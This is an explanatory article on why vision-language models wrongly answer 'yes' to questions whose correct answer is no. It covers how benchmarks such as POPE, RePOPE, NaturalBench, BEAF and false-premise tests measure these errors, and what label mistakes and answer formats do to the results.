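# Overconfident "yes" answers in vision-language models: measuring and correcting errors on questions whose correct answer is no

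## What it means for a model to say yes too often

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read documents, look over medical scans and check claims about what a picture shows. Much of this work involves yes/no questions. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a kitchen with a stove, a sink and cupboards, but no refrigerator, and asks, "Is there a refrigerator?" The correct answer is no, but the model answers yes and gives that answer a probability of 95%.

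The error is understandable, since most kitchens have a refrigerator. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, mention this pairing as typical of hard test questions, which ask about an absent object that usually appears alongside the objects in the picture. A question is negative if its correct answer is no and positive if its correct answer is yes, whatever its grammar, so "Is this kitchen missing a refrigerator?" would be a positive question about the same photograph.

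### How the model arrives at a yes

LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023 that researchers still use for much of the detailed work on this problem, has the usual three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into a grid of 576 patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small connecting network converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the patches and the user's question as one sequence. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) outlines how developers train such a system. They train the encoder and the language model separately, align the two on captioned images, and then fine-tune the whole system on images with instructions and answers. The language model has therefore learned a lot about what to expect in a kitchen before it processes any images.

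Text comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For a yes/no question two of these scores matter. Jayakumar and Thilak put 9,000 such questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version with 7 billion parameters, always taking the highest-scoring token, and the first token was "Yes" or "No" every time. If we leave all other tokens aside and write g for the logit of yes minus the logit of no, then

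P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)).

A logit gap of 0.2 between yes and no gives yes a probability of 55%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%, but the user sees "yes" in both cases.

The formula also shows how a model can have a preference for yes. Suppose training has added one logit in favor of yes on every question, whatever the image. In the kitchen example, the image alone might produce a gap of −0.5, a hesitant no. The added logit raises the gap to +0.5, and the model answers yes with 62% probability. If the question is instead about a refrigerator in a photograph of an empty beach, the image alone might produce a gap of −6. The added logit raises it to −5, and the model still firmly answers no. The preference is equally strong in both cases, but it causes an error only when the image gives weak evidence for no.

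### Wrong answers, leanings and misplaced confidence

Discussions of "yes-bias" often fail to distinguish between a wrong yes, a general preference for yes, and overconfidence in a wrong yes. A wrong yes is a single yes answer to a question whose correct answer is no. A preference for yes, which is what "yes-bias" properly means, is a model's tendency across many questions to answer yes more readily than the evidence in the image justifies. Overconfidence concerns the probability the model assigns to a yes answer, which may be far higher than the share of such answers that are correct.

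The table below gives invented results for three models on the same 100 questions, 50 positive and 50 negative. For simplicity, each model gives all its yes answers the same confidence.

| Invented model | Positive questions answered yes (of 50) | Negative questions answered yes (of 50) | Yes-rate | Yes answers that are correct | Confidence in each yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
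| B | 48 | 32 | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 40 | 10 | 50% | 80% | 99% |

Model A wrongly answers yes to ten questions, but it has no preference for yes because it also wrongly answers no to ten. Its confidence is about right. Model B strongly prefers yes, giving that answer to 80 of the 100 questions when it is correct for only 50, yet its 60% confidence gives users an accurate idea of how often it is wrong. Model C gives exactly the same answers as A, and its only fault is that its 99% confidence is too high, which can't be detected from the yes and no answers alone.

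The separation has limits. A model can have misplaced confidence in a wrong yes only if it gives one. The yes-rate (the share of all questions answered yes) rises above the base rate (the share whose correct answer is yes) only when wrong yeses outnumber wrong noes. Counting answers therefore cannot reveal a preference on a test where the model makes no mistakes, such as the beach photograph.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether a model says yes too often. A model that answered yes to all 100 questions would score 50% if the correct answer to half of them was no. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) makes this point about its own test, in which models judge whether two photographs show the same individual animal.

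Real models show the same patterns, less neatly. In the hardest third of their test, Jayakumar and Thilak found that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to 182 of 1,500 negative questions. It also answered no to 326 of 1,500 positive ones, so its yes-rate was 45.2% against a base rate of 50%. Those are wrong yeses from a model that, on these questions, leaned slightly towards no. Something closer to model C appears in *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026), where models judged whether two people in a conversation about maps had understood each other. When the models had the maps as well as the text, the yes-rate was 72.7% and the base rate 72.1%, almost a perfect match, but confident errors fell specifically on the questions whose answer was no. (Without the maps the yes-rate was only 51.5%, so the maps did push the models towards yes. The push merely happened to end near the base rate.)

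The size of the general preference for yes depends heavily on the task. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, measure it as the distance between yes-rate and base rate. On Winoground, a test with captions that differ only in word order, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes 95% of the time against a base rate of 50%. The same model answered yes 49.7% of the time on questions about randomly chosen absent objects, which shows no visible preference, and 42% of the time on MME, a broad test that includes recognising landmarks and films. Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to fine detail, with the preference strongest where the right answer depends on a small difference between two images or two captions. That fits the head-start picture but does not prove it.

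Studies can report different yes-rates for the same model on the same test. On the hard questions, Jayakumar and Thilak measured a yes-rate of 45.2%, while Chan and colleagues report 57.9%. The accuracies are nearly equal, at about 83% and 82%. Jayakumar and Thilak ran a compressed version of the model, which may partly explain the difference, but neither study isolates the cause.

Newer models can also favour yes. *VaPR* (2025) reports that fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, like LLaVA-1.5, do so on a test built from paired images and questions, even where the answer is no. But models can also favour no. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), the researchers replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, and several models then answered no to every question about a finding, except any they left unanswered.

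The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) distinguishes between systems that cannot tell true from false and systems that can but assert too readily. Requiring more evidence before each yes is a sensible remedy for the second kind. Applied to model A, it would remove some invented objects but also make the model miss more real ones.

### Skewed questions in early datasets

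The bias toward yes is older than today's models. The original dataset for visual question answering, from *VQA* (2015), held some 614,000 questions that people had written about photographs. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Yin and Yang* that a program could get 68% of the yes/no questions right by always answering yes, and that a neural network that never received the image got more than 78%. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that, for questions beginning "Do you see a", answering yes without looking at the image scored 87%. Yes was so often correct because the question writers could see the picture, and people seldom ask whether there is a clock tower in a photograph unless they can see one. The answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was yes 98% of the time.

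The skew between yes and no depended on a question's wording, so balancing the overall totals would not have removed it. For instance, the answer to "Is the man standing" was no in 69% of cases, and a model can learn that without any image. Each question needed one image where the answer was yes and another where it was no. Zhang and colleagues started with clipart, asking workers to change a scene as little as possible to flip the answer. For real photographs, Goyal and colleagues showed workers 24 similar pictures and asked them to pick one for which the same question had a different answer. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs.

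When Goyal and colleagues tested two leading systems of the time, both trained on the old data, on the balanced data, their accuracy on yes/no questions fell by 10.8 and 12.4 percentage points. Training on the full balanced set recovered 7 of those points for one system and 4 for the other. Workers could not find a suitable partner image for 22% of the questions, so the balance was incomplete, and a program that always answered yes still scored 61% on the new test's yes/no questions.

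Balanced data did not solve the problem for later models. In 2023, Li and colleagues tested the first vision-language models built on large language models. The original LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl answered yes to more than 95% of questions about whether an object was present, although the object was absent in half of them. Their accuracy was 54% and 53% respectively, barely better than chance.

### Asking about a dog and assuming one

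A false premise is something false about an image that a question either asks the model to confirm or takes for granted. If a photograph has no dog, the model can correctly answer "Is there a dog?" with no. But "What colour is the dog?" takes the dog for granted, so the model must point out that there isn't one. If it replies "brown", it has accepted the false premise as fully as if it had answered yes to the first question.

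Yes/no questions can also carry assumptions. "Is the dog brown?" assumes there is a dog, but the same photograph has none. A model's recorded answer may be "no" whether it detected that the dog was missing or responded as if there were a dog of another colour.

VQA v2 deliberately covers only the first kind of difficulty. Goyal and colleagues told their workers that anything a question assumed also had to be true of the partner image, so "What is the woman doing?" required a picture with a woman in it. That was reasonable for a dataset about looking closely at images, but it means that a model could do well on these pairs without ever having to reject an assumption.

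### Who bears the cost

In medicine, a wrong yes can lead to a further scan or a biopsy for something that is not there, which burdens first the patient and then the clinician who has to rule it out. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, asked nine leading commercial models closed questions such as "Is there a polyp?" On 288 unedited images without any lesion, the models claimed the finding at rates ranging from 9% for Gemini 4 Argon to 31% for GPT-6.1 Sol, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 23% and GPT-6 Astra at 28%.

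Gurram also digitally erased lesions from images and asked the models again. The models claimed the finding in 41% to 62% of cases, but some of those answers may have been correct. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images had been edited, still reported a finding in over half of their readings of the erased images, so some traces of disease probably remained. Colonoscopy was the only image type for which their readings suggested the erasure had worked, and the commercial models still claimed 45% of the erased polyps.

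Models can also invent plausible findings without being asked a yes/no question. Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trick-or-Treat*, asked three leading models to describe 40 synthetic clinical photographs, most of them showing something normal or harmless. The models invented a significant abnormality in 25% to 37.5% of the photographs. When the researchers added a chest X-ray that suggested a disease, the rates for the same photographs rose to between 45% and 57.5%, though Gemini 4 Argon's increase, unlike the other two models', could have been due to chance. In one case, GPT-6 Astra correctly described pale-yellow nail polish, but when the photograph was shown next to an X-ray compatible with yellow nail syndrome, it described discoloured, thickened nails instead. As in the example of the kitchen and the refrigerator, the context made something absent seem plausible.

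A hospital may still prefer a model that is somewhat biased towards yes, if a missed tumour is worse than an unnecessary scan. It can only make that choice if it knows how large the bias is. Overconfidence can't be justified in the same way, because it prevents clinicians from using the model's confidence to decide which findings to check again.

When someone uses a model to check a photograph, a wrong yes can also mislead people who never asked the model anything. A user who asks "Does this picture show the flood in our town?" and is wrongly told yes may pass the picture on to others who believe it. AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking charity Full Fact now examines, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). In an earlier test, Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims in circulation, and more than one repeated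 misinformation, in some cases after the charity had already published a correction. These errors were of many kinds and do not establish a preference for yes. But a person checking a rumour usually asks whether its claim is true, so when the rumour is false, the correct answer is no.

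## Building a test set of questions whose correct answer is no

Negative questions are easy to write because most objects are absent from any given photograph. But the measured error rate depends on which absent objects the questions name. A model shown a kitchen without a refrigerator may correctly answer no when asked about a giraffe but wrongly answer yes when asked about a refrigerator. The error rate also depends on the balance of negative and positive questions, and on whether the objects labeled absent are really absent.

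### Choosing what to ask about

The best-known test of this kind is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. The 9,000 questions that Jayakumar and Thilak put to LLaVA-1.5 came from POPE. Its photographs come from MSCOCO, a public collection in which annotators looked for 80 types of object in every picture, so a picture with no refrigerator label should contain no refrigerator.

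Li and colleagues took 500 of these photographs, each with more than three labelled objects, and wrote six questions about each. Every question has the form "Is there a chair in the image?", with only the object changed. Three of the questions name objects that are labelled in the photograph and three name objects that are not, so "no" is the expected answer to exactly half of them.

The test has three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random version draws them by chance. The popular version uses the three most common object types in the whole collection that are missing from the photograph. For the adversarial version, Li and colleagues ranked object types by how often they appear alongside the objects in the photograph, then took the three highest-ranked types missing from it. For the kitchen, an absent object might be a giraffe in the random version, a car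 in the popular version and the refrigerator in the adversarial version.

Each version has 1,500 positive and 1,500 negative questions. The positive questions are the same in all three, so any real difference between versions comes from the absent objects in the negative questions. InstructBLIP was the most accurate of the five models that Li and colleagues tested in 2023. Its hit rate, the share of positive questions it answered yes to, stayed between 93% and 94%. Its false-acceptance rate, the share of negative questions it answered yes to, was 16% on the random version, 31% on the popular one and 45% on the adversarial one, as calculated from the published figures.

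The choice of objects hardly mattered for the weakest models of that year, because they answered yes about nearly all of them. The original LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl answered yes to more than 95% of the questions on the random version and about 99% on the adversarial one. MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every question on the popular and adversarial versions. Current models do far better, but the random version is still the easiest and the adversarial version the hardest. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model from 2025, answers 92.1% of the random questions correctly, 89.1% of the popular ones and 87.6% of the adversarial ones.

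Li and colleagues chose the harder versions after studying which objects models invent when they describe pictures freely. Across four models, the ten most common of the 80 object types made up an average of 42% to 55% of the objects invented in a picture. In pictures with a dining table, the ten types that most often accompany one made up 56% to 66%. The researchers suspect that the cause is the fine-tuning data, much of which other teams had built from MSCOCO, and in which the same few objects recur. Their evidence is correlational because they did not retrain a model on different data.

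They also checked whether the wording of the template mattered. LLaVA's F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of yes answers that are correct, stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings. This is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter, because a model that always answers yes scores 66.7% on any balanced test, whatever the wording, and LLaVA almost always answered yes. A comparison with the models' own descriptions is more reassuring. When describing the same pictures, InstructBLIP mentioned none of the 1,303 objects it had said were absent, and MiniGPT-4 mentioned only 5 of 1,445.

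### Why pairs expose a model that always says yes

An always-yes model has a simple accuracy of 50% on a balanced test. If the test is built from matched pairs, each with one positive and one negative question, it can also be scored by paired accuracy, the share of pairs with both answers right. The always-yes model gets exactly one answer right in every pair, so its paired accuracy is 0%. A model that answers by coin toss also has a simple accuracy of 50%, but its paired accuracy is about 25%.

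The same reasoning works for models between these extremes. Start with the pairs in which the positive question is answered correctly, and take away those in which the negative question is answered wrongly. This takes away too much, because some of the pairs removed had both answers wrong and were never in the starting group. Adding them back gives

paired accuracy = hit rate − false-acceptance rate + share of pairs with both answers wrong.

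Paired accuracy is 100% − 100% + 0% = 0% for the always-yes model and 50% − 50% + 25% = 25% for the coin-tosser. A model that always answers no also scores zero, so a low paired accuracy shows that a model repeats the same answer, but not whether that answer is yes or no.

The simplest way to make a pair is to ask two questions about one image. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this by hand in *MME* for 14 tasks, from counting objects to recognising film posters. Each image has one question whose correct answer is yes and one whose correct answer is no. As Chen, Liu and Qiu (2026) explain in *Mask What Matters*, the score for each task is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, so the maximum is 200. A model that always answers yes scores 50, while random guessing would score 75 on average.

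Two questions about the same image differ in wording, and the wording can reveal the answer. *NaturalBench* (2024) gives an example of two recurring questions in MME. The answer was yes 97.5% of the time when the question was whether an artwork existed in the form of a painting, and always no when it was whether the artwork existed in the form of furniture. A model can get both right without the image. *NaturalBench* also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, without images, on half the questions from each of several popular tests. On the other half, GPT-3.5 scored well above chance, and on some tests it matched a LLaVA-1.5 that had been fine-tuned with the images.

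Keeping the question and changing the image is safer, as VQA v2 did with its 24 similar pictures. *NaturalBench* automates most of that work. The researchers searched a collection of captioned photographs for pairs in which two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, matched one photograph with the other's caption. Such photographs tend to look alike. Annotators discarded pairs in which one caption fitted both pictures. ChatGPT then used the captions to write two questions per pair, one with the answer yes for the first photograph and no for the second, and the other with the answers reversed. Two annotators answered each question for each picture, with "unanswerable" as a third option, and the researchers kept only the cases in which both agreed on the correct answer.

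The absent thing in such a question is usually a detail from a very similar picture, so it is highly plausible. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, got 86.1% of the individual answers right, but it answered a question correctly for both images only 73.4% of the time. It got all four answers in a group right 55.1% of the time, compared with 92.1% for people. (These figures include some multiple-choice questions.) Models did worse at answering one question about two images than two questions about one image, mainly because they repeated their answer when the picture changed.

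Part of the failure comes from where the models set the threshold between yes and no. The researchers adjusted that threshold separately for each question, so that a model had to give different answers for the two images. GPT-4o (2024) then got both right 94% of the time instead of 65%, and the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 did so 86% of the time instead of 39%. Some of that gain comes from forcing the answers to differ, since random guessing under that rule gets both right half the time. An ordinary user with one picture can't apply the rule. Even so, the models mostly gave a higher probability of yes to the image for which yes was correct.

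### Changing the picture by hand

Editing a single photograph gives the tester more control than using two similar photographs, which differ in many ways besides the one the question is about. *HALLUSIONBENCH* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains 165 original images, among them charts, maps and optical illusions, and 181 altered versions that experts made by flipping the images, masking parts or changing characters, objects and colours. One edit swapped Delaware and Arizona on a map, but GPT-4V still gave the answer that fits the real geography. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly for every version of the image.

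By that measure GPT-4V (2023) scored 28.8%, although 65.3% of its individual answers were right. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 did slightly better than random guessing on individual answers (46.9% against 46.0%) but clearly worse on whole questions (10.6% against 15.6%). A model with no ability would score higher on whole questions by guessing than by always giving the same answer. Guan and colleagues attribute LLaVA-1.5's result to its tendency to answer yes.

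In *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to everyday objects. They started with POPE's photographs and questions and erased one type of object at a time, so that the correct answer to "Is there an apple?" changes from yes to no while the rest of the scene stays the same. One program outlined the object and another filled the gap with plausible background. People then sorted the results and retouched those with leftover shadows or fragments, since a cat's tail on a sofa is enough to suggest a cat. The 500 original photographs yielded 1,727 edited ones.

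The 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP answered yes for 95.5% of objects before they were erased and for 84.7% afterwards. It got both answers wrong for 0.3% of objects, so its paired accuracy, the share with both answers right, was 95.5 − 84.7 + 0.3, or 11.1%. For Shikra, another model from 2023, yes answers fell from 83.9% to 31.6%, and paired accuracy was 52.7%. Moon and colleagues also counted repeated answers. InstructBLIP answered yes both times for 84.4% of the erased objects and no both times for only 4.2%.

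InstructBLIP's simple accuracy on the whole BEAF dataset was 71.5%. A model that always answered no would have scored 68%, because 68% of the questions are negative. Many of these ask about objects that were never in the picture.

If editing leaves traces of an erased object, a yes may be justified, as Gurram's erased lesions illustrated. Moon and colleagues had people check their pictures, and found that erasing one object changed the models' answers about other objects only 5% to 7% of the time. This suggests that the edits did not confuse the models in general, but it cannot show that every object was completely erased.

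### When the labels are wrong

All these designs depend on accurate labels of what is in the picture. Suppose a photograph shows a plate of coleslaw with a thin stripe of carrot, and the annotator missed it. The test includes the question "Is there a carrot in the image?" with no as the correct answer. A model that detects the carrot and answers yes is right, but the scoring program records a false acceptance. If the model gave its yes a probability of 99%, the program also records a confident error.

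The coleslaw example comes from POPE. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabeled the questions for all 500 photographs, with two people agreeing on yes, no or ambiguous for each question. The table gives the share of POPE's original labels that they found wrong or could not settle.

| POPE questions | Wrong label | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (the same in all versions) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
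| Negative, random version | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Negative, popular version | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Negative, adversarial version | 2.2% | 7.3% |

As expected, missed objects were rarer in the random version, which often asks about things unlikely to be in the image, such as a giraffe in a kitchen. The popular and adversarial versions ask about things that are likely to be there, such as a person behind glass or chairs behind a tennis player. If 2.2% of the adversarial labels are wrong, a perfect model would still be scored as having 33 false acceptances on 1,500 questions. PaliGemma2-3B, a model from 2024, had only 64, so missed objects could account for up to half of them.

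The yes labels were much worse. Annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The ambiguous cases often depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open models, most of them from 2024.

On the random version, the number of false acceptances nearly doubled for most models; Ovis2-4B's rose from 24 to 49, for example. The correct answer to about 140 questions had changed from yes to no, and many of these questions name something that resembles an object in the picture, which makes them harder than questions about randomly chosen objects. On the adversarial version, false acceptances fell slightly because questions about missed or disputed objects were no longer counted among those whose correct answer is no.

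By average F1 score, POPE's main measure, InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first place to tenth, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. All five models with an original yes-rate above 50% fell by at least six places, and the six models with the lowest yes-rates all rose. The old labels had counted calling a scooter a motorcycle as correct, so a model that correctly said no was marked wrong.

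Correcting the labels can reverse the apparent direction of a bias. On POPE, the version of LLaVA-NeXT built on the Vicuna language model had a yes-rate of 49.0% against a base rate of 50%, a slight lean towards no. After the corrections, its yes-rate was 46.5%, but the base rate had dropped to about 43%, so the same answers now lean towards yes. Simple accuracy can also mislead, because the corrected test is no longer balanced between yes and no.

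Label errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the recorded mistakes. In November 2026, Ding and Zhang scored their models against POPE's original labels, letting a small model answer alone when it was confident enough. Across all their tests, 240 of these answers were marked wrong, but RePOPE corrects or removes the POPE label for most of them. Anyone who collects confident errors from POPE without rechecking them may be studying the annotators' mistakes instead of the model's. Chen and colleagues use the corrected labels for the MSCOCO part of POPE, but two-thirds of the full version's 27,000 questions use images from other collections.

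Automatic labels do not avoid the problem. Li and colleagues also built a version of POPE using labels from SEEM, a program that divides pictures into labelled regions, instead of human annotations. With SEEM's labels, InstructBLIP's false-acceptance rate on the adversarial version works out at 71% instead of 45%. The researchers thought SEEM's finer divisions had made the questions harder. Objects that SEEM missed would also raise the rate, and the two effects cannot be separated using this comparison.

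Easy questions also stay easy after their labels are corrected. Neuhaus and Hein found that many of the models they tested got more than 90% of both the positive and the negative questions right, and they recommend adding a test whose absent objects are harder for models to rule out, such as DASH-B.

### Asking whether something is missing

A model that wrongly says there is a ball in the picture may favour the word "yes", or it may tend to report that things are present. Asking "Is there a ball in the image?" cannot distinguish between these tendencies, because both lead to the same wrong answer. In principle, we can separate them by asking "Are there no balls in the image?", to which the correct answer is yes if the picture has no ball. The table shows what different kinds of model would answer.

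| Invented model | No ball: "Is there a ball?" | No ball: "Are there no balls?" | Ball: "Is there a ball?" | Ball: "Are there no balls?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | no | yes | yes | no |
| Always says "yes" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Always reports a ball | yes | no | yes | no |
| Recognises balls but ignores the negation | no | no | yes | yes |

The last row is a problem because a model that reports a ball every time and also ignores the negation would answer yes to all four questions, exactly like a model that favours the word "yes". The test therefore works only for models that understand negated questions, and many do not. Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*, noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B and CogVLM2 often gave inconsistent or seemingly random answers to "Are there no balls in the image?", even when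 they had answered the plain question correctly. They mention this only in passing and give no error rates.

They saw the same with "Isn't there a ball in the image?" In ordinary English, that question has the same correct answer as "Is there a ball?", so a tester who reversed the answers for every question containing a negative would mark correct replies as errors. People's replies to "Are there no balls?" can also be unclear, since "No, there aren't any" is a natural way to agree. "Is it true that the image contains no balls?" is less ambiguous.

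Larger tests confirm that negation itself is hard for these models. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, used language models to negate questions from existing datasets, creating 7,379 two-choice questions. Overall, the 20 models they tested did much worse on these than on the originals. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found that models often performed at chance level on tasks such as choosing the right caption when the captions contained negations.

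In NegVQA, performance first fell as models got larger, then improved beyond a certain size. Two models from the same family could therefore differ on negated questions because one handles negation better, even if both favour "yes" equally.

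## Testing questions that take something false for granted

If a photograph shows a chair but no dog, both answers offered in "Is the dog to the left or to the right of the chair?" are wrong. The model has to reject the assumption that there is a dog. POPE doesn't test this, because all its questions, such as "Is there a dog in the image?", can be answered correctly with yes or no.

A model can therefore pass one test and fail the other. If it leans towards no, it will do well on POPE's absent objects even when it gets little evidence from the image, but that leaning doesn't help it answer a question that offers only left or right. Such questions also have no yes-rate, and a person or another model usually has to read a free-text reply and decide whether it accepts that there is a dog.

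### From missing objects to other false premises

Questions of this kind were rare in 2023. Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, found that only about 0.4% of the questions in existing datasets had an answer such as "none", "nobody" or "nowhere". They used ChatGPT to generate 29,500 more about photographs from the OpenImages collection. When they asked it for a whole question at once, human checkers accepted only about half of a sample that had already passed an automatic filter, and 12% of the questions asked about something that was in the picture. The checkers accepted about 92% of the questions produced in smaller steps, in which ChatGPT listed objects that the photograph's caption did not mention, a program put one of them into a question template written by people, and ChatGPT reworded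 the result.

Lovenia and colleagues tested ten models, which gave the expected answer to between 0% and 5% of NOPE's questions. With about 3,200 similar questions from older datasets included, the best model, GIT, reached 9.5%, compared with 41% on ordinary questions.

That gap exaggerates the problem. The scoring program required an exact match, so if the expected answer to "Where is the spoon in the picture?" was "nowhere", the correct reply "There is no spoon in the picture" scored zero. Accepting any of eight negative words raised GIT's score to 17.9%, but still gave no credit for that sentence. The ordinary questions also came from nine other datasets, so they differed from NOPE's in much more than their premises. A comparison within NOPE is more informative. Models fine-tuned for question answering did worse when the absent object was closely related to the scene, the same pattern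 as in POPE's adversarial version.

A premise can be false even if every object it mentions is present. "Why are the three dogs running?" is a faulty question about a picture of two dogs. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, sort premises into three types with thirteen subtypes:

| Type | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Perceptual | existence of a thing, visual attributes, number, state, written text, meaning of symbols |
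| Cognitive | spatial relations, interactions, parts and wholes, emotional state, scene |
| Reasoning | logical relations, common sense |

Their pipeline is fully automated. A vision-language model looks for a premise of a given subtype in a photograph and writes a short caption that includes it. A language model then writes a question that states the premise as fact and asks about something else in the caption. True-premise questions keep the original premise, but for false-premise questions the language model first replaces it with an incorrect one.

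The test measures whether a model classifies each premise correctly as true or false. Li, Fang and colleagues report overall accuracy and two precisions, which are the share of "false" verdicts that are right and the share of "true" verdicts that are right. Neither precision shows how many false premises a model catches, but the three figures together do. The share of questions that a model calls false is

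(accuracy − precision of "true") / (precision of "false" − precision of "true").

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, this is (75.9 − 70.9) / (84.0 − 70.9), or 38%. Since 84% of those verdicts were right, the model correctly rejected premises in 32% of all questions. It called the other 62% true, and 29.1% of those verdicts were wrong, which adds 18% of all questions in which it missed a false premise. False premises therefore make up 50% of the test, and the model caught 32 out of every 50. The same calculation for all four untrained models gives these approximate results:

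| Model | False premises caught | True premises accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 32% | 93% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50% | 81% |
| InternVL3-8B | 54% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64% | 88% |

All four models tend to accept what the question states. LLaVA-OneVision's "false" verdicts were right 83% of the time, but it gave so few that it missed two thirds of the false premises. Each model was most accurate on the reasoning type. A breach of common sense may be noticeable from the question alone, so success there is weaker evidence that a model checked the picture.

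### The same object in a plain question and in a premise

To measure the effect of a false premise, a tester has to ask about the same absent object with and without that premise. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *PVFH-Bench* with 258 MSCOCO photographs. For each photograph, the model Qwen3.5-Plus picked a clearly visible object and a similar-looking absent one, such as a newspaper and a magazine. Each photograph had four questions, two about existence and two built from eight spatial templates, for a total of 1,032.

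The table shows the share of correct responses. The average covers ten models, five of which appear twice because the researchers also ran them with step-by-step reasoning.

| Example question | Correct response | Average | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Plus with reasoning | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | yes | 97.4% | 98.8% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | no | 77.8% | 79.8% | 78.3% | 62.8% |
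| Is the (some other absent object) in the upper or the lower half? | reject | 72.8% | 93.8% | 63.2% | 19.4% |
| Is the magazine in the upper or the lower half? | reject | 43.5% | 74.8% | 36.8% | 1.9% |

Putting the magazine into a premise lowers average accuracy by 34 percentage points. Some of that drop is due to the format, since a model that guesses gets half of the plain questions right but never rejects a premise by choosing between "upper" and "lower". Comparing answers on individual photographs is more informative. When the models used reasoning, more than two thirds of their errors on the last type of question concerned objects they had correctly said were absent when asked directly. A test like POPE, which only asks directly whether an object is present, would have missed those errors.

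Reasoning lowered accuracy on the last type of question from 60.9% to 40.2% across the five models tested with and without it. For example, Qwen3.5-Plus was asked whether a licence plate was to the left or the right of a street sign. Its reasoning stated that the image contained no licence plate, then considered which nearby sign the user might mean, but the model still answered that the plate was to the right.

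### How the answer format changes the result

*MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests false premises with yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Its benchmark has over 41,000 pairs of images and questions in eight categories. One category, visual false premises, includes questions that assume something absent is present, such as "What is the dog holding?" when there is no dog. It also includes questions that give a false attribute to something present, such as "What color is the man's hat?" when the man is bareheaded. The paper reports a single score for both kinds, so its results do not show which is harder.

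Several models wrote the questions, three models had to agree on whether each question was answerable, and people then reviewed all that remained. The researchers tested 18 models. The table shows how often seven of them correctly refused to answer questions with a visual false premise.

| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 58% | 20% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44% | 16% | 84% |
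| GPT-4o | 46% | 18% | 60% |
| o1 | 60% | 18% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60% | 2% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 20% | 10% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2% | 4% | 6% |

No model refused more than 28% of the multiple-choice questions. A list of options probably makes a model more likely to pick one, as "left or right" does. The ranking also depends on the format. Claude Opus 4.6 ties with o1 for first place on yes/no questions but is well behind most models on open-ended ones. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that each is based on 50 questions, so small differences mean little.

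A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model checked the image. When Zhu and colleagues withheld the images from a set of their questions, Gemma-4-26B refused 92% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 4% of the time. Refusing is sensible when there is no image, but the result may also mean that some questions sound unanswerable, or that Gemma tends to refuse whatever it is shown.

### What counts as rejecting a premise

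"There is no dog" clearly rejects the premise that there is one, but "I can't answer that" is harder to score because the model may have refused for some other reason. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) therefore sort refusals into those that point to missing or contradictory evidence, those that cite safety, and those that give no clear reason. They tested three open models on harmless but unanswerable questions, some with false premises. When they added an instruction to refuse unsafe requests and answer harmless ones normally, one model, InternVL3-2B, refused 10 to 13 percentage points more often. The images and questions were the same, so counting every refusal as correct would have shown an improvement unrelated to how well the model recognized what was in the image.

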